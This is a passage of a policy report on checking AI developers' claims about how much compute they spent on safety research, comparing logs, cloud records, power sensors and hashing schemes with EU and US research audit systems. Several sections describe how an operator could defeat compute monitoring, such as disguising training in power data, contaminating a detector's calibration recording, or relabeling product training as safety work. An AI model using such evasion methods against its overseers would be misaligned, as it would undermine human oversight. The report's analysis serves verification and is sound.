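A developer that owns its data centre keeps the logs, owns the meters and employs the people who could explain them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that governments would not have to rely on the developer's word. Three of the layers are security features built into the chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

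Private auditors cannot draw on an intelligence agency, but they can already conduct interviews. Baker and colleagues describe interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Auditors can use Baker and colleagues' list of people who would know about an undeclared cluster, which includes builders, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff as well as AI researchers. Finance staff, for example, would have to pay the electricity bill for a secret training run even if an engineer kept quiet about it.

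Security features in chips are much further from being ready to measure compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that puts on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes. Replacing existing chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

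Simpler checks are already available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, says in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. The *Summary* also notes that some of the tools for checking rival states would be excessive for domestic companies, which tend to be less hostile and less willing to break the law. This seems right for most audits of voluntary commitments. An auditor who reads the logs, checks them against invoices, replays part of a run and interviews staff should catch careless accounting and most exaggeration, though a determined cheater could still fool her.

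### What cloud providers can add

When a developer rents compute, the provider has its own record of the hours used. Neither company has much reason to accept a billing error that favours the other. The auditor should get the usage statement directly from the provider, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a formal version of this for enforcing US export controls. Twice a year, the provider would collect each customer's allocation logs and bills, and any utilisation or power data it has. It would then estimate the customer's total FLOP, compare the jobs with the billed hours, and report to the government or an accredited auditor. They think governments and companies could put this in place within about a year, and rate its effectiveness as medium.

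US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, so an auditor checking a safety commitment would need the developer's consent. This shouldn't be difficult to arrange, since the developer could instruct its cloud providers to answer the auditor's questions.

Cloud records also have gaps. A customer can spread its work over several providers, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information. An auditor with access to the developer's accounts can search for payments to undeclared providers, though a subsidiary or business partner might have made them. Bills may also cover processors that the customer reserved but never used. A provider that has invested heavily in the developer is also a less independent source than one that only sells it computing power.

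### Power meters

Electricity is attractive as evidence because processors cannot run without it, and an outsider can attach their own meter to the cable. Several recent preprints have tested how much an outsider could learn from such a meter.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and quieter periods in which the processors exchange results, usually about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the data centre's power use. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the paper's method detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the meter needed to take only two readings a second. The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at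 least 87% of the disguised runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

These detection rates come from simulated power data, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it.

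*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware, though with only one processor and a small model. Kimpson recorded the processor's electric current while it was idle or answering requests, then had software flag any current that differed from those recordings. The software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among the requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

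However, the operator could defeat this method by interfering with the recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm's threshold, or 90 seconds in about half an hour. The software then missed one form of hidden training completely, with no sign of a fault. Testing it with undisguised training didn't reveal the problem, because the software still detected that. An auditor using this method would need to control exactly what the machine did during the recording.

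Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing was done. An operator can reduce the energy each calculation takes, for example by using simpler number formats or a lower voltage, and use the saved energy for hidden work without changing the total. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a number format that the chip handles faster. Extra restrictions, such as letting an outsider rerun the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9%.

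Even 5.9% is a lot on a large cluster. Applied to the 31 million GPU-hours in the worked example, it would come to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18% of the declared training run. An auditor can use power readings to detect that a supposedly idle building is busy, but she shouldn't use them alone to certify a total.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Logs, code and training data reveal how a developer builds its models, so the developer will want to limit what leaves its premises. The simplest solution is for the auditor to read them there, under supervision, and take away only agreed totals. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already check the logs of their monitoring devices on site. A published report could then give percentages without disclosing how many processors the developer owns.

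Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a much more ambitious system, meant to let rival governments check each other's data centres. Devices on the network cables would calculate a hash of the data passing through, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. The inspector would receive the hashes while the data stayed with the developer.

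Later, the inspector could pick some hashes at random and require the developer to load the matching data onto an isolated set of computers on its own premises. Those computers would confirm that the data matched the hashes, rerun the calculation and check it against the agreed rules. The developer and the inspector would each supply some of the computers, and the system would release a verdict only once both sides' computers had produced the same one. If the developer couldn't produce matching data, it would fail the check. If the rerun gave a different answer, somebody would have to investigate, since the cause might be a lie or a technical fault.

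The storage and computation needed for these checks look manageable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that storage for a similar scheme would cost about €22.5 million for a data centre with 100,000 processors, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. For work that answers users' requests, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that rerunning random samples would take between about 0.001% and 0.16% of a large service's daily computation. These figures are only estimates, and Cankaya is still asking specialists to find flaws in his design.

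A developer could adopt a small part of this now by giving its auditor a hash of its scheduler log at the end of each month. If anyone edited the log before the annual audit, the hash would no longer match. This would take very little work, though it wouldn't show that the log was complete when it was hashed.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, invoices, chip counts and interviews | Usable now | Auditor works on site and removes only agreed totals |
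| Replay of part of a training run | Usable now, with the developer's help | Code and data stay on the developer's machines |
| Usage statements from cloud providers | Usable now by consent; a formal system might take a year | Statement gives hours, not code or data |
| External power sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulation | Sensor records electricity, not content |
| Network devices with hashes | Draft design that needs building and testing | Only hashes and verdicts leave the building |
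| Compute meters inside chips | Needs new hardware | Chip could report totals without content |

### Why purpose is harder to establish than quantity

An auditor can check how much computing power was used by comparing the hours on the meter with the hours in the log, because a processor can't spend the same hour at full speed on two jobs. This comparison can't show what the computing power was used for, since two jobs with different purposes can leave identical records. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback could use the same GPU-hours and produce the same power readings whether it served safety research or a product.

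Most of the technical proposals don't try to establish what a computing job was for. The power sensors are meant to detect training regardless of its purpose, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deals only with whether the operator ran undeclared work. Cankaya acknowledges that a job's intended purpose can be hard to define in a program, and suggests keeping the evidence so that better software can examine it later. That may expose a disguised job that went undetected at the time, but it won't settle disagreements about what counts as safety research.

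Auditors can learn more by looking at what happened before and after the job. A research proposal dated before the job started is good evidence of its purpose, and much better than a justification written for the auditor. Afterwards, the auditor can check who used the results. If the safety team analysed them and nobody developed the checkpoint further, the job was probably research. If the checkpoint became the starting point for the next commercial model, the developer should explain why, although a genuine experiment can turn out to be useful in a product.

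Counting shared work as safety research causes the biggest distortion. Safety researchers often study the same large models that the company sells. If the developer in the worked example counted the model's training as safety research because its safety team later examined the model, it could add 26.6 million GPU-hours to a safety total of half a million. A commitment like OpenAI's 20% pledge needs to state in advance how much shared training counts, if any.

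Some jobs will still be impossible to classify, and the auditor should report them separately. Suppose a developer used 100 million GPU-hours in a year, of which 6 million were clearly for safety and 3 million were for mixed purposes. The auditor can report a safety share of between 6% and 9%. That range is enough to establish that a promise of 5% was kept or that a promise of 10% was broken. If the promise was 8%, the result depends on how the mixed jobs are counted, and the developer should have written down a rule for that before the year began.

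## Technical reviews and financial audits in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, uses different people to check a project's science and its accounts. Experts in the field judge whether the researchers did the work they promised, and auditors test whether the claimed costs were genuine and eligible. Organisations accept both checks when they sign the grant agreement.

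Under Article 25 of the European Commission's *HE MGA — Multi & Mono* (2026), the model agreement for Horizon Europe grants, reviews and audits both examine whether the participants carried out the project properly and met their obligations. The distinction between them comes from the Commission's guide for grant holders, *Checks, audits, reviews and investigations*, which says that reviews typically focus on the technical work, while financial audits look for material misstatements in the accounts. A review may also cover the budget, so an expert can take into account that a project has spent nearly all its money on half its work.

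### What Article 25 allows

In the table, the funder is the Commission or the EU agency that awarded the grant, and a participant is any organisation that receives part of it.

| | Internal check | Project review | Audit | Investigation or audit by another EU body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | The funder | The funder, with outside experts if needed | The funder's auditors, a central audit service or an outside firm | The anti-fraud office (OLAF), the European Public Prosecutor's Office or the Court of Auditors |
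| Notice | None specified | Formal notice, which starts the review | Formal notice, which starts the audit | None specified; separate EU rules apply |
| Access | Costs, reports and deliverables | Further information, meetings, sites and premises | Complete accounts, individual salary statements, sites and premises | Much the same as an audit |
| Can the participant object to an outsider? | No outsider involved | Yes, on two grounds | Yes, on the same two grounds | No such right in Article 25 |
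| Right to reply | None specified | 30 days to comment on the report | 30 days to comment on a draft | None specified |

The funder can start a review or an audit at any time during the project and afterwards until a deadline set in the grant's data sheet. Participants must keep their records at least until then, and longer if an examination or a lawsuit is still under way. Article 25 sets no minimum notice period for a visit.

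A participant can object to an outside expert or audit firm only on grounds of commercial confidentiality or conflict of interest. A company could object to a reviewer who works for its main rival, for example, but not to one with a reputation for being strict. This power is narrower than OpenAI's power to approve the members of Transluce's team. It also isn't a veto, because Article 25 doesn't require the funder to accept the objection.

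Auditors must take the participant's comments into account in their final report. The agreement contains no such requirement for project reviews, where the participant comments on a report that the reviewers may already regard as finished. The requirement seems more important for reviews than for audits, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether an experiment was good enough, while a salary payment can be checked against bank records.

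The consequences are mostly financial. The funder rejects ineligible costs and can recover the money if it has already paid them. For fraud, substantial errors or a serious breach, it can reduce the grant in proportion to the problem's seriousness and duration. Serious breaches include doing the work improperly and refusing to cooperate with a review or an audit. The funder can also suspend payments if it suspects fraud, substantial errors or a serious breach, but it must first explain why and allow 30 days for comments.

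If reviewers find a problem during a project, the funder may ask to change the work plan. It can also suspend a grant because the research has lost its scientific or technological relevance, even if every invoice is in order.

If a participant can't adequately document a cost, the funder treats it as ineligible and doesn't reimburse it. By contrast, the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can only report that a request was refused.

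### One project and two routes

Suppose a university, a hospital and a software company receive a grant to test AI software that reads chest X-rays. Their work plan promises 10,000 labelled images in month 18 and a report in month 30 on how well the software works in hospitals that supplied none of its training images.

After month 18, the funder notifies the university coordinating the project that it is starting a review. Two radiologists and a statistician read the documents, ask for a sample of the images and visit the hospital. They find that all 10,000 images arrived on time and came from the same hospital. The partners have met the number in the work plan, but the images can't support the report due in month 30. The experts record this, and the university replies that two other hospitals withdrew. The funder could then agree to change the plan so that the partners collect images elsewhere.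 If the partners had claimed that the images came from five hospitals, the funder could reduce the grant because they submitted false information.

A year later, auditors visit the university and compare the personnel costs it claimed with employment contracts, payslips, time records and leave records. They find that €24,000 of the €600,000 claimed was for days when the researchers were on holiday, and the funder rejects that amount. The radiologists had no reason to check leave records, just as the auditors have no reason to ask where the X-rays came from.

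Article 25 neither requires reviewers and auditors to share their findings nor forbids it. Both sets of findings can lead to the same penalties, which the funder decides, so only the funder is in a position to combine them. This could be useful if, for example, the time records showed that the project's statistician spent four days on the image set when the plan had allowed sixty. If the university claimed only four days, the auditors would see nothing wrong, but the reviewers would want to know about the shortfall.

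Experts can ask how a project used its resources, so they could discover this themselves if they thought to ask. To make this less a matter of luck, the funder could give each team a short list of matters to pass on, such as a large gap between the planned and actual time on a task. Timing also matters, because an audit that starts after the final payment can recover money but can't improve the experiment.

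### From one grant to others

Errors at a university often come from how it keeps its records, so the same error may appear in all its grants. If an audit or review finds systemic or recurring errors, the funder can extend the finding to other EU grants the participant received under similar conditions. The errors must have a material effect on those grants too, and the funder must send the participant a list of the affected grants before the deadline for audits.

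Suppose the university in the example charged for holidays because its time-recording software allowed it, and it used the same software for 12 other EU grants with €5 million in personnel costs. Suppose also that the auditors found an error rate of 4%. The university would have 60 days to comment, submit corrected financial statements for all 12 grants, or propose and justify a different correction. If it did not correct the statements, the funder could apply the 4% rate to the personnel costs of the other grants and reject another €200,000.

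Extension makes a small audit much more powerful, because the same finding could cost the university €224,000 instead of €24,000. If it stood to lose only €24,000, the university might decide that fixing its software wasn't worth the trouble. The opportunity to recalculate is an important protection, because 4% in one department may be a poor estimate for another. An isolated mistake by one researcher shouldn't affect other grants.

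The rule covers findings from reviews as well as audits. If reviewers found that a laboratory routinely changed its work plans without telling the funder, that finding could be extended to other grants in the same way. A weak experiment is different, because the fact that one set of X-rays came from a single hospital is very weak evidence about the quality of the university's battery research.

### Less auditing for low-risk participants

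A participant can also ask the funder to examine its accounting system in advance. In a systems and process audit, auditors test the participant's internal controls and then a sample of its financial statements, and rate the participant as low, medium or high risk. They might check that the time-recording software rejects hours entered on holidays, then look for such hours in real claims.

Low-risk participants get fewer or less detailed audits. They also need fewer certificates, which are independent auditors' statements that the costs in a claim are eligible. *Systems and process audit procedure* gives the threshold for a certificate as €725,000 for low-risk participants instead of the usual €430,000.

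Two groups of participants can apply. Those in the first use unit costs, flat rates or lump sums based on their own documented accounting practices. Those in the second have formal written procedures for calculating costs, and have had at least 150 projects under the previous EU research programmes and have at least three current ones. Small companies are unlikely to qualify for the second group.

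The arrangement makes sense because a good system prevents errors in every claim, whereas an ordinary audit finds some of them afterwards. But if staff later stop following the system, fewer people will be checking. A low-risk rating reduces financial checks but not project reviews, which is right because good payroll software doesn't affect whether an experiment was well designed.

### Lump-sum grants

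In an ordinary Horizon Europe grant, the funder reimburses what the participants spent. In a lump-sum grant, the funder and the participants agree a price for each work package (a defined part of the project) before the work starts. If the price for collecting the X-rays is €500,000, the funder pays €500,000 once the work package is complete, whether the participants spent €400,000 or €600,000.

According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, experts check before the grant is signed that the estimated costs are reasonable. Experts later assess whether the participants properly implemented the work. The European Commission does not audit the costs of lump-sum grants, because participants do not claim actual costs. Reviews focus on the technical work or on other obligations in the grant agreement.

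Lump sums remove the most common kind of error, because the university can't charge for holidays if it doesn't charge by the day. According to Ufuk Avrupa's *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report 2024 financial year* (2025), the Commission argues that lump sums shift attention from costs to the content of projects and reduce administrative work.

But lump sums also give participants a reason to cut corners. Collecting every X-ray from one hospital is cheaper than collecting them from five. Under an ordinary grant, the partners would claim less and the EU would keep the saving, whereas under a lump sum the partners keep it. Reviewers therefore need to be better at spotting poor work than under an ordinary grant, and they need a work plan that specifies how many hospitals to include.

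Funders should also pay for experiments that fail. If a project's partners test their software properly and find that it doesn't work in other hospitals, they have done the work and produced a useful result. Paying only for successful results would encourage researchers to report success even when an experiment failed.

There is little evidence yet on whether the reviews are adequate for this purpose. The Commission wants lump sums to make up at least half of the budget for Horizon Europe's calls by 2027, but they accounted for only about 15% of the grants signed in 2024. The Court of Auditors examined just one lump-sum payment for that year. It found a problem, which it could not quantify, with the estimate of equipment costs.

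Ufuk Avrupa describes what appears to be the same case, a biomedical project in the Netherlands. The participant had not reported some changes to its budget, and the Commission paid the full amount anyway. The Commission also had not yet completed its post-payment technical reviews of lump-sum grants, so it had given up cost audits for these grants before anyone knew how well the reviews worked as a replacement. The Court recommended that the Commission review how it uses lump sums. In January 2026, it also asked for clearer rules on funding not linked to costs in the proposals for the next EU budget period, according to Agence Europe's *European Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe*.

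The EU's pandemic recovery fund shows the risks of paying national governments for reaching agreed targets instead of reimbursing their costs. According to dpa-AFX's *Rechnungshof warnt*, the Court found that nine of 37 payments in 2025 broke the rules. Luxembourg had promised a telemedicine application for all its residents but developed one for a small group, and the EU's member governments approved the smaller target. The Court's president, Tony Murphy, called adjusting targets to fit actual progress "very risky" in The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*.

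A fund that pays governments for reforms is very different from a research grant, but a research funder could make the same mistake if it let participants rewrite a work plan after they had failed to meet it. Projects sometimes need to change direction, so the funder should ask participants for the change and the reason before the work package ends.

### Error rates

The Court of Auditors publishes an estimated error rate for each main part of the EU budget and regards anything above 2% as material. The rate for the part that covers research, transport, digital and space programmes was 3.2% in 2024, down from 3.3% in 2023. The Court audited spending of €19 billion, so 3.2% is about €600 million.

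To estimate the error rate, the Court examined a representative sample of 127 payments and added errors found at EU agencies and research partnerships. It found errors in 32 of the payments, or 25%. The error rate is much lower than 25% because a payment with an error can still be mostly correct. Errors that the Court could put an amount on were more common in research, affecting 26 of the 99 research payments and two of the other 28.

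The Commission's estimate for the same part of the budget was 1.6%, which is within the range of 1.4% to 5.0% given by the Court's sample. The actual figure for a single year could therefore be below the 2% threshold. But the Court's estimates for 2020 to 2024 were all above it, from 2.7% to 4.4%, and the Commission's figure has been near the bottom of the Court's range in most years. If the difference were due only to chance, the Commission's estimate should sometimes be higher than the Court's.

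Part of the Commission's estimate was also based on a target, because the Commission began auditing completed Horizon Europe spending only in the second half of 2024 and had no error rate for the programme. Two of the bodies that manage the money, the digital department and the European Research Council's executive agency, used their own target of no more than 2%. The Court nevertheless considered their reports fair.

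For 2025, the Court put the error rate for the whole EU budget at 3.8%, up from 3.6%. The Brussels Times, which doesn't give a separate figure for research, reports that the Court uses a random sample and regards the Commission's estimates as minimums. According to Antena 3's *CCE*, the Commission reported a final rate below 2%, after corrections, for programmes that reimburse costs, and said the two bodies' estimates are not directly comparable because their mandates differ.

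Most of the errors are in staff costs. Ufuk Avrupa reports that the Court found errors in staff costs in 24 of the 99 research projects. Some participants used estimates instead of actual costs or charged for days when staff were absent. Four projects had errors in the costs of researchers on loan from another organisation. Other participants claimed for conferences unrelated to their projects, included social activities, or used the wrong exchange rate.

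Horizon Europe replaced hourly rates with daily ones to make personnel costs easier to calculate. In five of the 34 Horizon Europe projects in the sample, participants kept using the old method or misapplied the new one, and three of the five claimed the wrong amount as a result. The Court found no significant difference in errors between Horizon Europe and its predecessor, Horizon 2020. According to Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor*, it reached the same conclusion for 2025 about a group of EU research partnerships that includes those for supercomputing and AI. Some of these errors may disappear as people get used to the new rule, but simplification hasn't yet produced a visible improvement.

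### What an error rate says about the research

The Court's error rate measures money that recipients did not use according to the rules. The Court cautions that it doesn't measure fraud, inefficiency or waste, dpa-AFX reports. The rate is also almost no guide to whether the research was good, because a laboratory could make an important discovery and still add to the rate by using last year's exchange rate in its accounts.

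Errors in a project's financial claims may be weakly connected to the quality of its research. If a university claims for 50 days of work that nobody did, its project probably got less attention than planned. People who are careless with time records might also be careless with data, though the European Court of Auditors doesn't test this in its audits.

The Court reviews results separately, but at the level of whole programmes. It found that fewer than half of the performance indicators for Horizon 2020 showed that the programme had met its goals or was on track. It also found gaps in the records behind the data, which it said significantly weakened the data's reliability. Even reliable indicators would show only whether a programme met its targets, which it could do with many flawed studies.

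### Which parts would suit a compute grant

A developer with a public compute grant receives processor time instead of money. Payslips, daily rates and VAT receipts would be of little use to its auditors, because the grant doesn't pay for those things. Confirming a safety team's salaries, for example, wouldn't show whether the developer had used its 50,000 GPU-hours on a product. Cost records would be useful if the funder gave the developer money to rent processors, since the auditor could then compare the cloud bills with the claim.

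The general terms of Article 25 would transfer almost unchanged. A developer could let experts and auditors onto its premises, object to an outsider who had a conflict of interest, and have 30 days to answer a draft report. The rule on unsupported costs would be especially valuable because the funder would treat compute hours as misused if the developer couldn't show what a job was for. The developer would then have a good reason to write down the purpose of each job before running it.

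A compute grant already resembles a lump sum, because the funder provides a fixed amount and mainly wants to know what the developer did with it. Technical reviewers would therefore do most of the checking, and they would need a specific plan to judge the developer's work against. Unlike under the lump-sum model, however, the funder should require the developer to return unused compute hours. Otherwise the developer could do the safety research with little compute and use the rest of the grant on its next product.

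Extending findings to other grants would also work well. Suppose auditors found that 6% of the GPU-hours in a random sample of jobs had gone to product training, because the developer's scheduler labelled everything from one shared team as safety research. The funder could apply the 6% rate to the developer's other compute grants unless the developer relabelled the jobs correctly. If several funders had provided the compute, they would need an agreement to share the finding.

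A systems and process audit adapted for AI developers could examine how a developer labels and records its compute jobs. It would have to drop the requirement for 150 earlier projects, which would probably exclude nearly every AI developer. A low-risk rating should also lapse when the developer replaces its scheduler or reorganises its teams, which may happen more often than a university changes its payroll system.

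The Court of Auditors looked at 11 cases in which organisations had used EU research money to give smaller grants to others. The organisations were supposed to pass on certain obligations from their EU agreements. They passed on all of them in three cases, only some in two, and none in six. When a compute grant goes through a host university, the funder's audit rights could likewise stop at the university, so the funder should see the developer's signed access terms before releasing any processor time.

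## Single audits and project reviews in United States federal research

American universities and non-profit organisations that spend enough federal money must hire an auditor each year to test whether they followed the rules attached to it. The auditor doesn't judge the research. For the large scientific machines it pays for, the Department of Energy sends a panel of specialists to judge the technical work, cost, schedule, management and safety in a single visit, whereas Horizon Europe has different people review the science and the accounts. A university that builds part of such a machine could be subject to both the annual audit and the department's review.

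### What a single audit covers

The yearly audit is called a single audit because it replaces the separate financial audits that each funding agency might otherwise demand. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Audit Requirements*, an organisation needs one if it spends $1 million or more of federal awards in a financial year. The threshold was $750,000 for financial years that began before October 2024, according to the accounting firm Pease Bell. Organisations below the threshold must still let federal officials inspect their records.

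The audited organisation chooses the auditor, usually a private accounting firm. It has to ask candidates for their latest peer review (another auditor's check of their work) and consider their experience, staff and price. It can't hire the accountant who prepared its claim for overheads if it recovered more than $1 million in overheads the year before.

The single audit requirement doesn't apply to for-profit companies, so a federal agency that gave a research grant to a commercial AI developer would have to write its own audit terms. If a university passes federal money on to a company, the university must set out the company's obligations in their agreement and can also require audits before and after the work.

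Some non-cash help counts towards the threshold. The recipient must value donated property or food, for example, at its market price or at a value the agency supplies. The rules don't mention computing time. If the government treated it the same way, a non-profit laboratory that used 500,000 donated GPU-hours worth $2 each would reach the $1 million threshold and need an audit.

### Which programmes the auditor tests

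A large university may have hundreds of federal grants, and the auditor doesn't test them all. She chooses "major programmes" by size and risk. Research grants normally count together as one programme, so she may not test a particular grant even in a year when she tests that programme.

Suppose a university spends $60 million of federal money: $40 million on research, $15 million on student aid and $5 million on a new energy-saving programme. At that total, a programme counts as large if it spends more than 3% of the money, or $1.8 million. The auditor must test every large programme unless it is low-risk. A low-risk programme must have been audited as a major programme in at least one of the last two audits and had no serious problems in the latest one. Research and student aid might qualify, but the energy programme can't because nobody has audited it.

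The energy programme is only 8% of the spending, and the auditor has to cover at least 40%, or 20% if the university as a whole has a clean record. Adding student aid would bring the total to 33%, so she could leave research for another year if the record is clean, but would otherwise have to include it. A large programme must be tested at least once every three years. The auditor must also consider smaller programmes and test some of them if they look risky.

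This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, though it reveals little about what happened in any one laboratory. An auditor of an AI developer's compute use could choose projects the same way, but should also test a few at random. Otherwise, staff who know the thresholds could put doubtful work in a small project that has never had a problem.

For each major programme, the auditor uses the compliance supplement, a guide from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It sets out the main requirements for the largest federal programmes. An auditor who covers the listed requirements for one of those programmes has met the rules, provided that the list is up to date. Agencies revise their parts of the supplement each year and are supposed to focus on requirements whose breach is likely to cause fraud, waste or improper payments. If a programme isn't listed, the auditor must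 work out its requirements using the supplement's guidance.

A similar supplement for AI safety frameworks would make audits of different developers easier to compare. But it would need frequent updates, because tests written for older models might miss the main danger in newer ones.

OMB proposed a broad rewrite of the federal grant rules in May 2026, but Congress has barred it from finalising the rewrite through 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Pease Bell says the proposal would keep the $1 million single audit threshold and refine the audit rules without overhauling them.

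### Findings and follow-up

Audit findings include weaknesses in internal control, such as a payment system that lets staff approve their own expenses, and material breaches of the law or the award's terms. They also include questioned costs, meaning spending that appears to break a rule or lacks proper documents. Auditors must also report known or likely fraud.

At the invented university, the auditor might test $200,000 of payments from the energy programme and find $4,000 without receipts. That is 2% of the sample, which would suggest about $100,000 across the whole $5 million. She must report questioned costs as a finding if either the known or the likely amount exceeds $25,000 for one type of requirement, and here the likely amount does. The funding agency then decides what the university must repay.

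Each finding must state the rule, what the auditor found, the cause, the effect, and whether the problem looks isolated or systemic. It must also include a recommendation and the views of the organisation's officials. Most of this would work for an audit of an AI developer. Stating the cause would be particularly useful, because a missed safety test might come from a staff shortage, a confusing procedure or an executive's order to skip it, and each needs a different remedy.

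The organisation then writes a corrective action plan that names a person and a completion date for each finding, or explains why it disagrees. The agency has six months to decide whether the finding stands. The following year, the organisation reports what it has done and the auditor checks whether the account is reasonable. A seriously misleading account becomes a new finding. Most reports are public in an online archive called the Federal Audit Clearinghouse.

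Follow-up depends on agencies acting on the findings. An organisation can declare that a finding needs no further action if two years have passed and the agency isn't pursuing it and never issued a decision. A valid finding can therefore lapse because a busy agency ignored it. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found that the archive could not identify organisations that should have submitted an audit but hadn't.

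### How good the audits were

Federal inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in government agencies, examined the quality of single audits with help from three state auditors. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007) presents the results. The reviewers randomly sampled 208 of the 38,523 audits that the archive had accepted between April 2003 and March 2004 from organisations spending at least $500,000, then the threshold.

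The reviewers sampled large and small audits separately, because a simple random sample would have included very few large ones. They read the auditors' files for up to three major programmes in each audit and let the auditors dispute the problems they found. They didn't check the auditors' work on the organisations' general financial statements.

| | Organisations spending $50 million or more | Other organisations | All |
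|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that year | 852 | 37,671 | 38,523 |
| Audits reviewed | 96 | 112 | 208 |
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The percentages are estimates for all the audits that year, with margins of error of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points at 90% confidence. "Limited reliability" meant that the problems raised doubts about part of the auditor's conclusions. An audit was unacceptable if nobody could rely on the auditor's opinion about at least one major programme, or if the auditor had to correct a serious error in the report and reissue it.

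Acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the money in the sample, but nearly all the sampled money came from large organisations, which the reviewers had deliberately over-sampled. Weighting the two groups by their actual spending gives about 87%. This figure is rough because the reviewers didn't design the sample to estimate dollars, but it suggests that acceptable audits covered most federal money even though most audits weren't acceptable.

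An unacceptable audit usually means that the auditor's files lacked evidence of the tests behind her opinion. It doesn't show that anyone misspent the money. Of the 40 unacceptable audits of smaller organisations, 36 had no evidence of testing for most or all of the requirements in at least one major programme. Some auditors said they had done the work without writing it down, but a reader of the audit can't tell whether they did.

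In 16 of the 208 audits, the report listed a programme as major when the auditor hadn't audited it as one. In one large school district's audit, the programme had spent over $26 million. The reviewers thought these were careless mistakes, but an agency that trusted the report might have supervised the district less closely.

These results describe audits from more than 20 years ago, and nobody has repeated the review. GAO reported in 2024 that OMB had not designated anyone to conduct a government-wide review since 2007. OMB said recipients had asked it to wait until they had time to comply with new rules, according to Thompson Grants' *GAO Scrutinizes FAC Functionality, Lack of Single Audit Quality Review*. The current rules require such reviews but let OMB decide how often, so OMB can keep postponing the next one.

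Single audits may have improved since 2007, as training and guidance have changed, or they may have got worse. Audits of AI developers will also need quality reviews, and whoever requires the audits should set a date for the first review when the audits begin.

### Whether hiring the auditor made the audits weak

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, which is the worry about Anthropic's payments to Accenture. The 2007 study provides some evidence on this, although the reviewers didn't examine how organisations hired their auditors.

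They recorded whether the auditor was a private accountant or worked for the government. One further audit, signed jointly by both kinds of auditor, was acceptable.

| Auditor | Acceptable audits of large organisations | Acceptable audits of other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Private accountants | 52 of 87 | 49 of 106 |
| Government auditors | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |

Government auditors did better with both groups, so the size of the organisation doesn't explain the whole gap. An agency can't easily replace a state auditor for being strict, which fits the theory that hiring matters. But government auditors did only 14 of the audits, and the reviewers warned against projecting from these counts. Government auditors probably also do this kind of work more often than small accounting firms, so the gap could come from experience.

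Private accountants sometimes found problems but left them out of their audit reports. In 22 of the 208 audits, the files or a separate letter to management described a problem that the auditor should have either reported as a finding or explained omitting. One auditor found required items missing from 13 of 225 files on people receiving housing or similar subsidies, but wrote in the audit notes, "All issues were resolved by them and hence no findings." Another auditor told a housing agency's managers about a $6.6 million write-off of unexplained differences in its property records but left it out of the audit report.

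One would expect this kind of failure from an auditor who wants to keep a client happy, but it doesn't prove that motive, because the auditors may have honestly misunderstood what they had to report. The reviewers blamed a lack of understanding or acceptance of the reporting rules, and thought vague guidance may have contributed.

Most of the other problems don't look like favours to a client. The reviewers estimated that 61% of audits lacked evidence that the auditor had tested internal controls in at least some areas. About 18% showed signs that the auditor had used out-of-date requirements, which an auditor trying to please a client would have little reason to do. The reviewers thought that a lack of professional care played some part in most of the weak audits. They recommended clearer standards, at least 16 to 24 hours of compulsory training, and better ways to penalise bad auditors.

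Those penalties were weak at the time. The rules on single audits suggested sanctions against the audited organisation but none against the auditor. Agencies could ban an auditor from federal work under other rules, but some officials said they rarely tried because they expected it to take a lot of effort and money. An auditor could therefore do poor work for years with little risk of being penalised, regardless of who had hired her.

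The results also varied widely among organisations that choose their own auditors. In the sample, 24 of 30 colleges and universities had acceptable audits, compared with 32 of 76 other non-profit organisations. The colleges' results suggest that choosing the auditor does not always lead to an unacceptable audit. The colleges may have had better records, more experienced auditors or larger budgets, and some public universities may have used state auditors.

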